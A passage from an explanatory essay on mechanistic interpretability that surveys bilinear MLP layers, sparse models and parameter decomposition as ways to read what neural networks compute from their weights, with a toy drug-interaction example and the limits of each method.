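The parts were specific enough for the researchers to edit the model by hand. They changed one so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. The edit is still a partial success at reading weights, because the researchers knew which part to change and what to change it to.

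### Layers that multiply instead of switching

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, changed the architecture. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and has no ReLU. (The Qwen neurons that Cammarata examined also multiply two sums, but models of that type first pass one of the sums through a nonlinear function.) A single bilinear unit can handle the hospital's two drugs:

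fall in pain = (A − B) × (A − B) = A² + B² − 2·A·B

This gives 0 with neither drug, 1 with either one alone and 0 with both. The term −2·A·B shows directly that the drugs cancel each other out. The same formula applies at every dose, because no unit switches on or off.

The output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of two inputs, so a reader can multiply out the weights and list how every pair of inputs interacts. Two layers that compute the same function give the same list, even if their weights differ. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units therefore doesn't change the list, though it can change some importance scores.

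For the 46 variables in the pneumonia data, the list would have 1,081 entries. Pearce and colleagues shorten such lists by rewriting them as a sum of a few patterns, each of which contributes

strength × (match between input and pattern)²

In networks that classify handwritten digits, many of the strongest patterns looked like pen strokes, such as the horizontal bar at the top of a 5. Keeping only a handful of patterns reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks with different random seeds also learned similar top patterns. Some networks had patterns concentrated on odd, isolated pixels, which let the researchers spot overfitting without running the network on any images.

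Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which solvers had to discover how a network sorted digits into "true" and "false". The network labeled an image "true" if it resembled one particular 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the images and a hint, while Pearce and colleagues read the rule from the weights alone. But they first had to train their own bilinear network on the task, because the method doesn't work on the original network.

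In language modelling, bilinear layers reached the same loss as a leading alternative when both were trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of text.

The main weakness is that the list describes only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and 46 variables have 211,876 such products. The method also doesn't cover attention. In a language model, Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", but the weights showed only how the features going in and out of the layer interact. They used sparse autoencoders to identify the features themselves.

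### How much of the opacity training could remove

Networks are opaque partly because of how they are usually trained. Drori's sparse and dense models had the same architecture and training data, but the sparse model's weights were easier to explain. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, its circuits got simpler. This is hard to reconcile with Søgaard's hypothesis that size alone makes networks hard to read, unless size means only the number of nonzero weights.

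The weights of the most capable models will probably remain hard to explain. Few developers would spend 100 times as much on a model that people can still only partly read. Bilinear layers are cheap enough to use, but they make only individual layers readable, not whole models. Parameter decomposition needs no change to training, but it describes even a small model inaccurately.

All three methods bear on the claim that nobody can read an input's contribution from the weights. A single bilinear layer disproves it for the layer's own inputs, since the list of products gives each input's effect at every value. The circuit for closing quotes disproves it for one narrow task. But a network with readable weights can still make wrong predictions for new patients. With a constant added to its inputs, a bilinear layer can also compute A + B − 2·A·B, which fits the same four patients as (A − B)².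 For half a tablet of each drug, this formula predicts half a point of relief, while (A − B)² predicts none.

None of the methods tests the claim that the learned rule changes during training, because all of them examine finished weights. A researcher could apply them to checkpoints, and this would be easiest with bilinear layers because their analysis needs no data. In the sparse models, the gradual removal of weights might itself force the model to change its rule, and the final circuit would not show that change.

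The claim about architecture also still holds, and two of the methods add settings that researchers have to choose by experiment. Gao and colleagues had to choose the share of zero weights as well as the width. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 parts and used about 10,000, a number that depends partly on how heavily they penalised parts for being active. In a bilinear network, researchers can judge how complicated the learned function is from the number of strong patterns, but only after they have chosen a width and trained the network.
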